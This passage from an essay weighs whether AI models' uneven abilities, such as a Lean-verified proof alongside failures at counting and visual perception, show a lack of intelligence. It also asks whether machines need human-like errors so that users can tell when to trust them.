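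The mugs example does not show that the models lack intelligence. Lean, the proof-checking system, confirmed every step of the Riemann proof, and the proof would be just as correct if Claude could not count at all. A checker can only confirm steps that someone or something else has found, so Lean's part in the success, which Marcus stresses, does not change this conclusion. One could define intelligence as learning the way people do, but that definition would not cover the ability to solve a problem that had been open since 1859.

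The opposite conclusion is just as unsafe. If a person can prove such a theorem, we can assume they can count mugs, because people with the harder ability almost always have the easier one. Current models often have the harder ability without the easier one, so neither result is strong evidence about the other.

### Does a machine need to be human-like?

A scientist modeling the mind wants the model to resemble people, including in their limitations. Centaur's ability to recall 256 digits therefore counts against it as a theory of human memory, though it would be an advantage in an assistant.

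Human-like learning might also make machines more reliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study. Most involved misjudged positions or miscounted objects, and partly hidden objects were a recurring problem. Infants expect a hidden object to keep existing, and a system that represented scenes as separate, lasting objects might avoid some of these errors. Longer reasoning is not an adequate substitute for such representations. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

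A machine can perceive better without perceiving as people do. The reliability score rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with no sign that OpenAI had copied human vision. People are also an imperfect standard, because a machine that copied them closely would copy their errors. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four of the study's participants named a real treaty. In mathematics, a proof checker is more reliable than a program that imitated any mathematician would be.

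People who work with machines have a different reason to care, because they need to know when to trust an answer. If machines failed where people fail, users could rely on their lifetime of experience with human mistakes. That experience is a poor guide to a system that fails in different places. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three, and no user could have guessed which variant it would be.

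But users can also learn an unfamiliar pattern of strengths, as they did with calculators, and tests like this one can help to identify it. Partial resemblance to humans may even make a system's mistakes harder to predict, since a system that converses like a person encourages people to expect human mistakes. Knowing what mistakes to expect matters more when the results are hard to check. A mathematician can ignore how a machine found a proof if Lean has verified it. Someone who asks a machine to count the people in thousands of photographs, and cannot recount them all, has to know what kinds of picture it gets wrong.
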